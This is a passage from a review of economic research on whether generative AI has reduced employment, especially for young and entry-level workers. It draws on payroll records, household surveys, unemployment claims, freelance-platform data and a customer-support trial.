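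They argue that the true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates. If AI reduces demand for graduates by doing what universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. If something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, ignoring education wrongly attributes the harm to AI. The data make it hard to tell which estimate is closer, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed quintile.

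In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell whether exposure was higher or lower, which suggests a general problem for graduates. But in occupations where under 30% have degrees, it fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed, so education cannot explain the whole gap.

The pandemic is another complication. In early 2020, when office staff could work from home and many other people could not, employment of young workers grew much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The gap rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The researchers attribute 13 points of the fall to the end of the boom. They point out that a simple correction should have stopped once the gap returned to its pre-pandemic level, which it had done by November 2022, but the gap kept falling for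 more than three years after that. This is a persuasive argument that a temporary boom was not the sole cause, but it does not rule out a lasting change that began during the pandemic.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. The American Community Survey, an annual government survey of households, shows a gap of 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, with an interval from −6 to +1. The comparable figure from ADP is 13 points. Limiting the survey to full-time employees barely changes its result.

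The two sources agree in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 points in ADP and 21 in the survey. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew faster in the exposed jobs in the survey. Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which affects how the survey weights respondents. Young people who would once have worked for ADP's clients may also have found work at smaller firms or start-ups. The payroll result is therefore more reliable for white-collar industries than for the American economy as a whole.

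Government records support the direction of the result. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses US records that match employees with their employers to compare industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth of these industry groups, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it held steady in less exposed industries. The fall came mainly from less hiring, and earnings growth slowed only slightly.

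Hiring rates in Tucker's data had largely recovered by early 2025, but this was because the workforce used to calculate them had shrunk. A firm with 100 young workers that hires 20 a year has a hiring rate of 20%. If it shrinks to 75 young workers and hires 15 a year, the rate is still 20%, but it hires five fewer people a year.

### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

Job advertisements suggest that the decline started before many people used language models, which would count against language models as the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply during the rest of the year. They argue that this fall in vacancies later reduced employment, as firms stopped replacing people who left.

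Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a similar conclusion in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), using Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. They report that job advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall behind those for other occupations before 2022. There was no further break in the trend after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior posts fell at about the same rate. This contradicts the idea that AI mainly reduced demand for beginners, although advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring.

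Frank and colleagues also found, using unemployment insurance records, that conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT's release. For each broad group of occupations, they estimated the risk that a worker was claiming benefits in each month from January 2015 to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a lower risk than builders or cleaners. This gap shrank sharply from early 2022 as the risk in exposed occupations rose, but that risk levelled off after ChatGPT's release.

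However, people who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment benefits. If AI reduces hiring without causing layoffs, as the payroll data suggest, claims data would not show most of its effect. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied the LinkedIn profiles of 10.6 million people. The graduates of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier graduates had at the same stage, and this too began before ChatGPT. They also took a smaller share of well-paid jobs overall, so the problem was not specific to AI. But the job records end in December 2024, so they cannot explain why the payroll gap widened in 2025 and 2026.

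#### The dispute over interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, which can lead firms to hire less. In Frank and colleagues' model, the rise in unemployment risk in exposed occupations follows the Federal Reserve's rate. The model produces a large apparent effect of AI when it omits this relationship, but exposure after ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more once the relationship is included. However, the interest rate is a single national series, so other changes with similar timing could fit the data about as well.

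Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, tested the idea differently, using estimates of how strongly each occupation responded to past changes in interest rates. They explain that AI-exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to these changes than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Accounting for this sensitivity left the 18-point gap unchanged. But the estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods, so they may understate how much the rate increases of 2022 affected office work.

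Tucker's estimate falls between these two positions. She attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to changes in monetary policy, but finds no evidence that these changes explain the rapid drop in hiring at the most exposed firms. Interest rates peaked well before the end of the payroll data, and the gap kept widening afterwards.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have accepted part of the criticism about timing. In some estimates they compare occupations within the same firm, to account for changes that affect the whole firm, such as a fall in its sales. Using this comparison, they found in February 2026 that the relative decline became noticeable only in 2024, and concluded that earlier losses were at least partly due to other causes. This timing fits the spread of AI at work better than a decline that began in late 2022 would.

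These within-firm estimates have become less certain. Earlier versions of the study used them for its headline results, a relative decline of 13% and later 16%. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) acknowledges that after the researchers improved their data processing, the estimates still pointed in the same direction but varied more with the choice of method. The 19% figure is simpler because it does not depend on a statistical model, but it therefore does not separate AI from other causes.

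### Layoffs among Californian graduates

The payroll data suggest that people who already have jobs are mostly safe, but records from California complicate this. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) counts new claims for unemployment benefits up to May 2026. Claimants report their previous occupation and education, so the researchers could separate graduates from other workers.

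Unemployment claims from exposed occupations did not surge across California as a whole. But among people with a bachelor's degree who had worked in the most exposed occupations, claims rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to over 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from graduates in the least exposed occupations rose less. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half and remained high relative to the rest of the state.

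The payroll and claims data can both be right. Departures in the payroll data include people who resign, so a fall in resignations could hide a rise in layoffs. The California increase is concentrated among graduates and in technology, and could disappear in a national average. Frank and colleagues found no general rise in unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release, but they did find one for computing occupations in a few states, including California.

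It is less clear that AI caused these layoffs. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting staff in 2023, when claims peaked. In the Bay Area, claimants' average exposure to AI began rising several months before ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues think the pandemic is a less convincing explanation for why claims were still high in 2026, but they do not present their results as proof that AI had an effect.

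They also checked whether the records would detect layoffs caused by AI, using six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to the technology. Claims from these firms' workers rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, especially among people from exposed occupations, and about 58% of those affected claimed within ten weeks. The data therefore pick up such layoffs quickly, but the test relies on the employers' own explanations, and some companies blame AI for cuts they make for other reasons.

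The increase in California was not concentrated among young workers. This does not show that employers spared them, because many young people have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits or don't know that they can claim. But it suggests that some established graduates may have lost their jobs because of AI or the technology slump while beginners were struggling to get hired.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

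Many jobs that language models can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by how easily they can be done remotely, and found a correlation of 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians are near the bottom. In a study that measures only AI exposure, an effect of remote work could therefore look like an effect of AI.

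Remote work could make beginners less attractive to employers. Managers need more time to supervise someone who is not in the room. Beginners also learn more slowly when they cannot watch and question their colleagues, so a firm has less to gain from training them. In research that Lambert and Schindler cite, software engineers who sat near their co-workers received 18% more feedback.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in the share of hires that went to junior workers. The table shows how many percentage points that share fell for each standard deviation of exposure, comparing occupations within the same state or region.

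| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | 1.69 | 1.42 |
| AI | 1.34 | 0.41 |

When the model includes both AI exposure and remote work, most of the apparent effect of AI disappears, while most of the effect of remote work remains. This result held for most alternative measures of exposure and in most countries, although in one set of British estimates both had significant effects. By 2025, about one in 20 hires of financial analysts had shifted from a junior to a more senior worker, relative to hires of carpenters.

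Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of junior workers, by about 1 percentage point, than firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work. They had no comparable measure of which firms had adopted AI, so they could not test the AI explanation in the same way.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that remote work explains much less of the gap. When they add Lambert and Schindler's measure to the payroll analysis, the gap shrinks only from 18 to 15 points. They also find a gap in exposed jobs that people rarely do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copy Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can, AI exposure still predicts a fall in the junior share of hires.

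The difference may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler's hiring records come mostly from LinkedIn profiles and classify people as junior by job title and work history, while the payroll study uses age. A 30-year-old who changes career can count as junior in the hiring records but not in the payroll study. The studies also measure different outcomes. A firm can lower the junior share of its hires by recruiting additional senior staff, without hiring fewer juniors.

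The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate tasks and made routine office work machine-readable. A firm that sends its junior analyst written instructions and gets a spreadsheet back can more easily give the same instructions to a language model. If this is right, researchers cannot neatly divide the decline between remote work and AI.

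### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't avoids some of the problems with measuring occupational exposure. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. In the May 2026 version of the paper, 10,433 of about 281,000 US firms (3.7%) were adopters, and they accounted for about 16% of employment in the data.

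Junior employment followed similar trends at adopting firms and other firms from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it declined at adopting firms, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment showed no such break in trend. Comparing junior and senior workers within the same firm, which controls for any shock that affects the whole firm equally, gave a similar result. Adopting firms hired fewer juniors but did not lose existing ones any faster.

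Other findings suggest that AI contributed to the fall. At firms that adopted AI, junior employment fell by about 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while senior employment in the same occupations continued to rise. Tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior posts, but not in those for senior posts.

The speed of the decline is puzzling, since firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior tasks soon. If those expectations were too high, the decline could be temporary. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that casts some doubt on this explanation. In it, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

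Adopters are also larger than other firms, and firms that switched to remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later, according to research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The comparison could therefore still include some effect of remote work. But many firms use AI without advertising for a specialist, and counting them as non-adopters probably makes the measured effect too small.

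Firms may also keep a junior post but change its tasks and the skills it requires. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for exposure to generative AI. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, about 52% of the decline came from firms advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs, and 39% from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. Advertisements for senior posts changed earlier, mainly because firms advertised fewer of the exposed jobs, while those for junior posts changed in both ways.

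Danish evidence points to much smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and, according to Lambert and Schindler, found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues report that Danish firms that adopted AI did not significantly change their employment patterns. Frank and colleagues describe a second wave of Danish data that also showed no measurable effect on earnings, although almost everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported their use.

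Earnings and hours are measured only for people who have jobs, so they can stay stable while openings for beginners fall. The finding about firms' employment is harder to reconcile with the 9% fall in junior jobs at American adopters. Denmark may differ from the United States. A survey can also count a firm as an adopter when its staff merely use a chatbot, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters had advertised for someone to change how the firm works.

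## Household surveys of employment, by sex, education and self-reported job loss

The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, covers people with and without jobs and records their sex and education. Payroll records cover only employees, so they omit a graduate whom no firm hires and don't show whether a clerk who leaves is now unemployed, studying or working for herself. Most studies based on the survey find no clear rise in unemployment that AI could explain, but several find that people now have more trouble getting into exposed occupations.

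### What the survey can measure

To count as unemployed, a person without work must generally have looked for it in the previous four weeks. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the number working or unemployed, so it can fall when people give up looking. Suppose that out of 100 young people, 81 have a job, 9 are looking and 10 are doing neither. The unemployment rate is 9/90, or 10%. If four of the nine stop looking and nobody finds work, the rate drops to 5/86, or 5.8%.

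Researchers usually give an unemployed person the exposure score of their last job. This works for a laid-off programmer but not for a graduate who has never had a job, so comparisons of unemployment by exposure leave out many of the people who may be most affected.

The survey's other weakness is its small sample. Brookings notes that it is much smaller than ADP's payroll data, which limits comparisons by exposure within narrow age groups. If the survey found 400 people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations one year, chance alone could move the count in a separate sample a year later by about 14% in either direction, enough to hide a real fall of 10%. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, Thompson asked Bharat Chandar, one of the economists behind the ADP study, why other research had found no effect on young people. Chandar said the payroll data's main advantage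 was its precision.

### Employment growth among men and women

Researchers can reduce this problem by pooling several years of interviews. Smith (2026) did so for the Pew Research Center in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, which compares employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. Pew scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 by how much generative AI could do or help with their important tasks. Carpenters scored 0.80, bank tellers 1.64 and software developers 3.10, according to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026).

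The table shows how much employment growth changed with each additional point of exposure.

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, no four-year degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |

These figures compare occupations and are not growth rates for the whole group. Software developers score 2.3 points above carpenters, so Pew's estimates imply that men's employment grew about 14 percentage points more (2.3 × 6.3) in an occupation like software development than in one like carpentry, and women's about half a point more. Among graduates, neither estimate was statistically significant.

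The overall gap comes mainly from men. In Pew's model, employment fell 4.9% for men and 0.1% for women at the bottom of the exposure scale, and rose 17.8% for men and 0.5% for women at the top. But women without degrees did worse the more exposed their occupation was.

Percentages can also exaggerate how many men gained jobs. Adkins (2026) explains in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that men without four-year degrees more often work in jobs with low exposure, such as truck driving and construction, while women with similar education more often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. If an employer has 95 female and 5 male receptionists, hiring one more man raises male employment by 20%, while losing five women lowers female employment by only about 5%.

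Some of the decline among women without degrees may also reflect rising education. When a secretary without a degree retires and a graduate replaces her, employment falls among women without degrees and rises among graduates, though nobody has lost a job. But men without degrees gained in the same kinds of occupation, so this could explain the gap between women and men only if women's education rose faster than men's or employers replaced departing women with graduates more often than they did departing men.

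### Losses that came before language models

Pew does not claim that AI caused the gap. Its comparison uses 2017–19 as the baseline and skips 2020–22, so it also captures changes to these jobs during the pandemic. Computers had also been reducing clerical work since the 1980s.

Other figures from the same survey help show when the losses occurred. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives the change in employment by broad occupation from 2019 to 2026 and from 2023 to 2026, using averages for the 12 months to March of each year. Office and administrative employment fell by 7.2% since 2019 but rose by 2.9% since 2023. Its 2023 level was therefore 0.928/1.029 = 0.902 times its 2019 level, a fall of 9.8%. The middle column below uses the same calculation.

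| Occupations | 2019 to 2023 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | −9.8% | +2.9% |
| Sales | −9.8% | −0.4% |
| Professional | +6.4% | +3.1% |
| Management, business and financial | +13.6% | +4.9% |

ChatGPT came out four months before the end of the 2023 period, so language models can explain very little of the fall in office jobs. Much of the decline Pew measured among women without degrees probably happened before employers used these models.

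It is less clear whether the older decline explains the gap between the sexes. Pew compared men's and women's employment growth within the same occupation, and a decline that affected male and female secretaries equally would not create a gap between them. The broad occupational figures also combine both sexes and all levels of education, so they can't show whether women without degrees kept losing office jobs after 2023 while others gained them. Repeating Pew's comparison for two periods before 2020 would show whether the gap is new.

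### Little sign of higher unemployment

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that it was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was widely used at work. Measures of exposure, automating use and complementary use were unrelated to changes in employment or unemployment. The Lab's analysis dated 14 October 2026 still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

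This method is good at detecting widespread displacement but poor at detecting harm to beginners. If an occupation has 1,000 workers, 80 of them aged 22 to 25, and a quarter of those young people's jobs disappear, total employment falls by only 2%. Hiring 20 more experienced workers would hide the loss completely.

Brookings reports that a 2025 study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations, and that this broadly held for several measures of exposure.

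Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found a similar result when they compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% with none. Unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group after ChatGPT's release, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They estimate that their test could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. That is enough to detect a white-collar equivalent of the 2007–09 recession, which would double unemployment among the most exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but the test could miss a rise of half a point.

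New graduates are a more sensitive test because many look for work at the same time. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. This group's unemployment rate is normally almost 2 percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike in unemployment, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

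Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. This added nearly 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the rate again did not rise significantly in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work remotely, which fits the argument that remote work, and not only AI, has hurt beginners.

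The Economic Policy Institute also points out that young graduates' jobs are much more exposed to AI than those of other young workers, yet unemployment has risen by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years. This is evidence against AI being the main cause of the weak job market for young people. AI could still have a smaller effect, hurting graduates while something else hurts young people without degrees.

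### Slower entry into exposed jobs

Unemployment can also rise without more layoffs if unemployed people take longer to find work. If a share *s* of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at about *s*/(*s* + *f*), ignoring people who enter or leave the workforce. With *s* at 1.5% and *f* at 30%, the rate is 4.8%. If *f* falls to 25% and *s* stays the same, the rate rises to 5.7%.

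Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, especially among young workers, because people are taking longer to find new jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory, however, found flat unemployment. The results may differ because Kaymak published eight months later, measured exposure by what AI can do instead of by observed use, or both.

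Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, also found in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* that job-finding rates had fallen most in highly exposed occupations since 2023. The decline was modest among people entering the workforce and larger among those who had lost or left a job, which suggests that established workers are affected too. But the economists measured exposure with Webb's patent scores, so their result may not be specific to language models.

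*Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) estimates that workers highly exposed to AI accounted for at most about a third of the national fall in the rate at which people leave unemployment. About half of the fall came from less exposed workers, and AI is unlikely to explain their part of it.

Many young people move straight from outside the workforce into a job without ever being unemployed, such as students who finish a degree in May and start work in June. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, found that fewer young people were making this move into occupations highly exposed to AI. Layoffs and slow job finding among the unemployed were not the main reason for lower youth employment there. The Richmond figures for new entrants cover only those already unemployed, so they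 would miss most of this change.

Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar slowdown by counting people aged 22 to 25 who reported a job they had not had the month before. The share starting jobs in unexposed occupations hardly changed, at about 2% a month. The rate of entry into the most exposed occupations was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. This result was only just statistically significant, and there was no similar fall among people over 25. Some young people may have stayed in their jobs, found other work or returned to education. Surveys also record job changes less reliably than employment status.

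The gap is wider in the most recent data, although its size depends on how it is calculated. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared workers aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49, using the survey up to September 2026. They found almost no relative decline among young people in exposed occupations up to June 2025, but they could reliably detect only declines of about 11% or more. From July 2025, the relative decline was about 12%.

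| Age group | Exposed occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | Almost unchanged | +8% |
| 30 to 49 | +9% | +4% |

The table shows changes in employment compared with January to October 2022. The number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed, so the gap comes from growth among young people in other occupations and among older workers in exposed ones. When Meng and Chen gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the decline shrank to 2% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no relative rise in unemployment among young people from exposed occupations.

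Their comparison with earlier downturns weakens the case that AI is the cause. Using employers' records for the same exposed industries, they found a relative decline in young people's employment of about 16% in the recent period, 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession. Young people's relative employment in these industries can therefore fall without language models. In the earlier episodes, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, which did not clearly happen this time.

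Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a much larger estimate of lost hiring, made by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The two organisations calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace, mainly because firms have not hired people. This assumes that the earlier growth would have continued, and the researchers acknowledge that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. They also report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, whereas the Economic Policy Institute reports growth in professional, managerial and office occupations. The measured change therefore depends on the data and on which jobs count as white-collar.

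### How many people report losing a job to AI

Other surveys ask people whether they have lost a job to AI. Dixon reports that about 3% of 1,250 US workers said in summer 2026 that they had. In a separate poll, 27% of people aged 18 to 34 said they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI.

The difference is mostly in the question. Suppose 3% of people have lost a job to AI, and each respondent answers for herself and nine acquaintances. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten has lost a job is

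1 − 0.97^10 = 0.26,

or 26%, close to the poll's result. If only 1% had lost a job, answers covering about 31 people would give the same result. One layoff can also lead many friends and former colleagues to answer yes, so the 27% cannot be an estimate of how many people lost jobs. It is better evidence of how many young people have heard of a case close to them, which may affect their opinions even if they have lost nothing themselves.

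The 3% figure is closer to a count of displaced workers, but it represents only about 38 people. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 2% to 4%, and the group is too small to compare by occupation, sex or age. Unemployment can also stay flat despite these job losses, because someone who lost a job and found another would still answer yes.

Both questions depend on respondents knowing why a job ended. An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or give another reason when software has taken over the work. Applicants rarely learn why a firm did not hire them, and graduates who cannot find a first job have no job loss to report.

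## Experiments and freelance markets

Researchers can't easily use payroll records and household surveys to separate the effect of AI from other changes that happened at about the same time. Studies of freelance platforms do this better because they compare occupations before and after a model's release. Trials of AI assistance compare workers who have a tool with workers who don't. Most find that AI helps inexperienced workers most, which is puzzling because firms seem to be hiring fewer of them.

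### Why freelance platforms react quickly

On a platform such as Upwork, a client posts a job, freelancers apply, and the contract often ends when the chosen freelancer delivers the work. A client who wants fewer freelance copywriters can stop posting jobs, while a company that wants fewer salaried copywriters must dismiss someone or wait for someone to leave. "There is little friction in this marketplace," the economist Xiang Hui says in WashU Olin's *AI tools cause a decline in freelance work and income* (2023). Many freelance jobs also consist of a single task, so a model that does the task well can replace the whole contract.

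The tools also have known release dates. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in April and July 2022, and ChatGPT on 30 November. If demand for designers falls after the release of the image generators and demand for writers falls after the release of ChatGPT, a general economic slowdown is a less likely cause. Remote work is also a less likely explanation than in the payroll data, because nearly all work on these platforms is remote, including the unaffected work that researchers use for comparison.

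### Losses after ChatGPT's release

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers who offered writing, proofreading and copy-editing with those in less affected occupations, such as video editing and data entry. After ChatGPT's release, the writers and editors got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to the others. Image generators had almost the same effect on designers and image editors, who got 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less.

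The 2% figure probably understates the loss of work. A writer's chance of getting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its previous level. The 2% figure was calculated by transforming the job counts in a way that approximates a percentage change only when the counts are large, but these freelancers started an average of one job every two or three months.

Before the release, work in the two groups had followed similar trends. Hui and colleagues also compared the affected freelancers with their own results in the same months of earlier years, which makes seasonal changes an unlikely explanation. But they collected the profiles only once, in April 2023, so anyone who had already closed an account is missing. The data also don't show whether freelancers found work elsewhere.

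Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured client demand using 1.39 million job posts from another large platform, dated July 2021 to July 2023 and grouped by the skills required. Their comparison group was "manual-intensive" work, meaning data entry and audio and video services. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, software and engineering had fallen by 21% relative to this group. Posts for image work fell by 17% after the image generators came out. The falls were larger in trades that people often searched for on Google together with the word "ChatGPT", which strengthens the evidence linking them to ChatGPT.

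Data entry is an odd comparison group, since the ILO places it among the occupations most exposed to generative AI. If ChatGPT also reduced demand for data entry, then demand for writing and coding fell by more than 21%.

In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison by dividing over 3 million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups by skill. They classed a group as substitutable if a non-expert could do the work with a language model's help, as complementary if the model helped substantially but the work still needed an expert, and as unaffected otherwise.

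After ChatGPT's release, freelance job posts for substitutable work fell by 24% relative to posts for unaffected work. Posts for unaffected work rose by 17%, so posts for substitutable work fell by about 11% from their earlier level (0.76 × 1.17 ≈ 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues put this fall at 7%, but they added the two percentages instead of multiplying. The loss was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less.

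| Type of work | Change in posts relative to the comparison group | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | −30% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Software, web and app development | −21% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Graphic design | −18% | Demirci and colleagues |
| 3D modelling | −16% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Engineering | −10% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% | Teutloff and colleagues |
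| Blog writing | −20% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Machine learning | +24% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| AI chatbots | +179% | Teutloff and colleagues |

Demirci and colleagues left out translation because Google Translate had already changed that market. Teutloff and colleagues found smaller losses for Arabic and Hebrew translation, which language models handled less well. In programming, they found that demand fell most for work with basic web languages, such as HTML and JavaScript, but grew for people who could build AI systems. They warn that the estimates for individual skills are less reliable than the overall result.

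### Follow-ups to 2026

These studies cover at most ten months after ChatGPT's release, when the models were much weaker than they are now. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers to March 2026 and compared the most exposed work, such as translation, with work that had no exposure, such as music production. Contracts for the most exposed work fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed work over the whole period after the release, and by 9.6% in the final four quarters, so they had not recovered after more than three years.

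Recent figures from OpenAI and Upwork show falling demand for freelance writing. Chin and colleagues report that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall in the two years to early 2025. Writing's share of all posts then fell from about 1.8% to 1.3% in a year. Over the same year, web development's share fell by 2 percentage points while mobile development's rose by 2.3, so coding work did not decline uniformly. According to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), Upwork's clients had less demand for repetitive coding but still sought experienced developers for complex projects.

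The evidence on images is less consistent. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* claims that AI tools have not reduced demand for illustration or for image and video editing. Upwork has a commercial interest in saying so, and its data with OpenAI show that illustration and graphic design lost a small share of posts, while video and animation gained share. Designers' early losses may have slowed, but the share of posts does not measure how much work remains.

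Chin and colleagues also tested whether freelancers lose the kinds of work that people most often do with ChatGPT. Of 63 categories of work, 43 were either relatively common in ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork, or less common and gained share. About half would fit this pattern by chance if ChatGPT use and changes in Upwork share were unrelated, so ChatGPT use is only a rough guide to which freelancers lose work.

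Many of the affected freelancers live in poorer countries. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20, who described changes in their tasks and stiffer competition. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, describes an "adoption bind" in which freelancers use the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. Neither sample is large enough to estimate lost income. Freelancers usually lack unemployment insurance, so losing contracts can hurt them sooner than a layoff would hurt an employee.

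### Whether experience protected freelancers

Hui and colleagues measured freelancers' quality by past earnings, number of jobs, client ratings and hourly rates, and found no sign that better freelancers lost less. Some of their estimates suggest that the best lost more, though many of these are not statistically significant. They suggest in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that weaker freelancers can now produce work close to the standard of the best, so clients have less reason to pay a premium for the best.

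Siddiq and Zhang found stronger evidence for this explanation. They used each freelancer's profile, work history and ratings to estimate how much these attracted clients before ChatGPT's release. In the most exposed work, the advantage of freelancers with strong profiles shrank by about 10% in the year to March 2026, relative to unexposed work. Demand also shifted by about 8% from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones. If clients had started to treat a high price as proof of quality, demand should have shifted toward expensive freelancers.

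This doesn't show that beginners gained, because the sample includes only people who won at least one contract in 2022 and still had a profile in 2026. It excludes anyone who tried to start freelancing after ChatGPT's release. Teutloff and colleagues looked at posts in which clients said they would accept an inexperienced freelancer. In complementary work, the number of these posts fell by about 15% relative to similar posts for unaffected work. Their estimates imply that both numbers grew, by about 14% in complementary work and 34% in unaffected work.

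Beginners may also find it harder to win the jobs that remain, even if established freelancers lose their premium. In the published version of *Who is AI replacing?* (2025), Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining posts for writing and coding were more complex and better paid, and that more freelancers competed for each one.

### Trials of AI assistance

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which covered 5,172 customer support agents at a company that gave some agents an AI assistant months before others. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster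 but their quality fell slightly.

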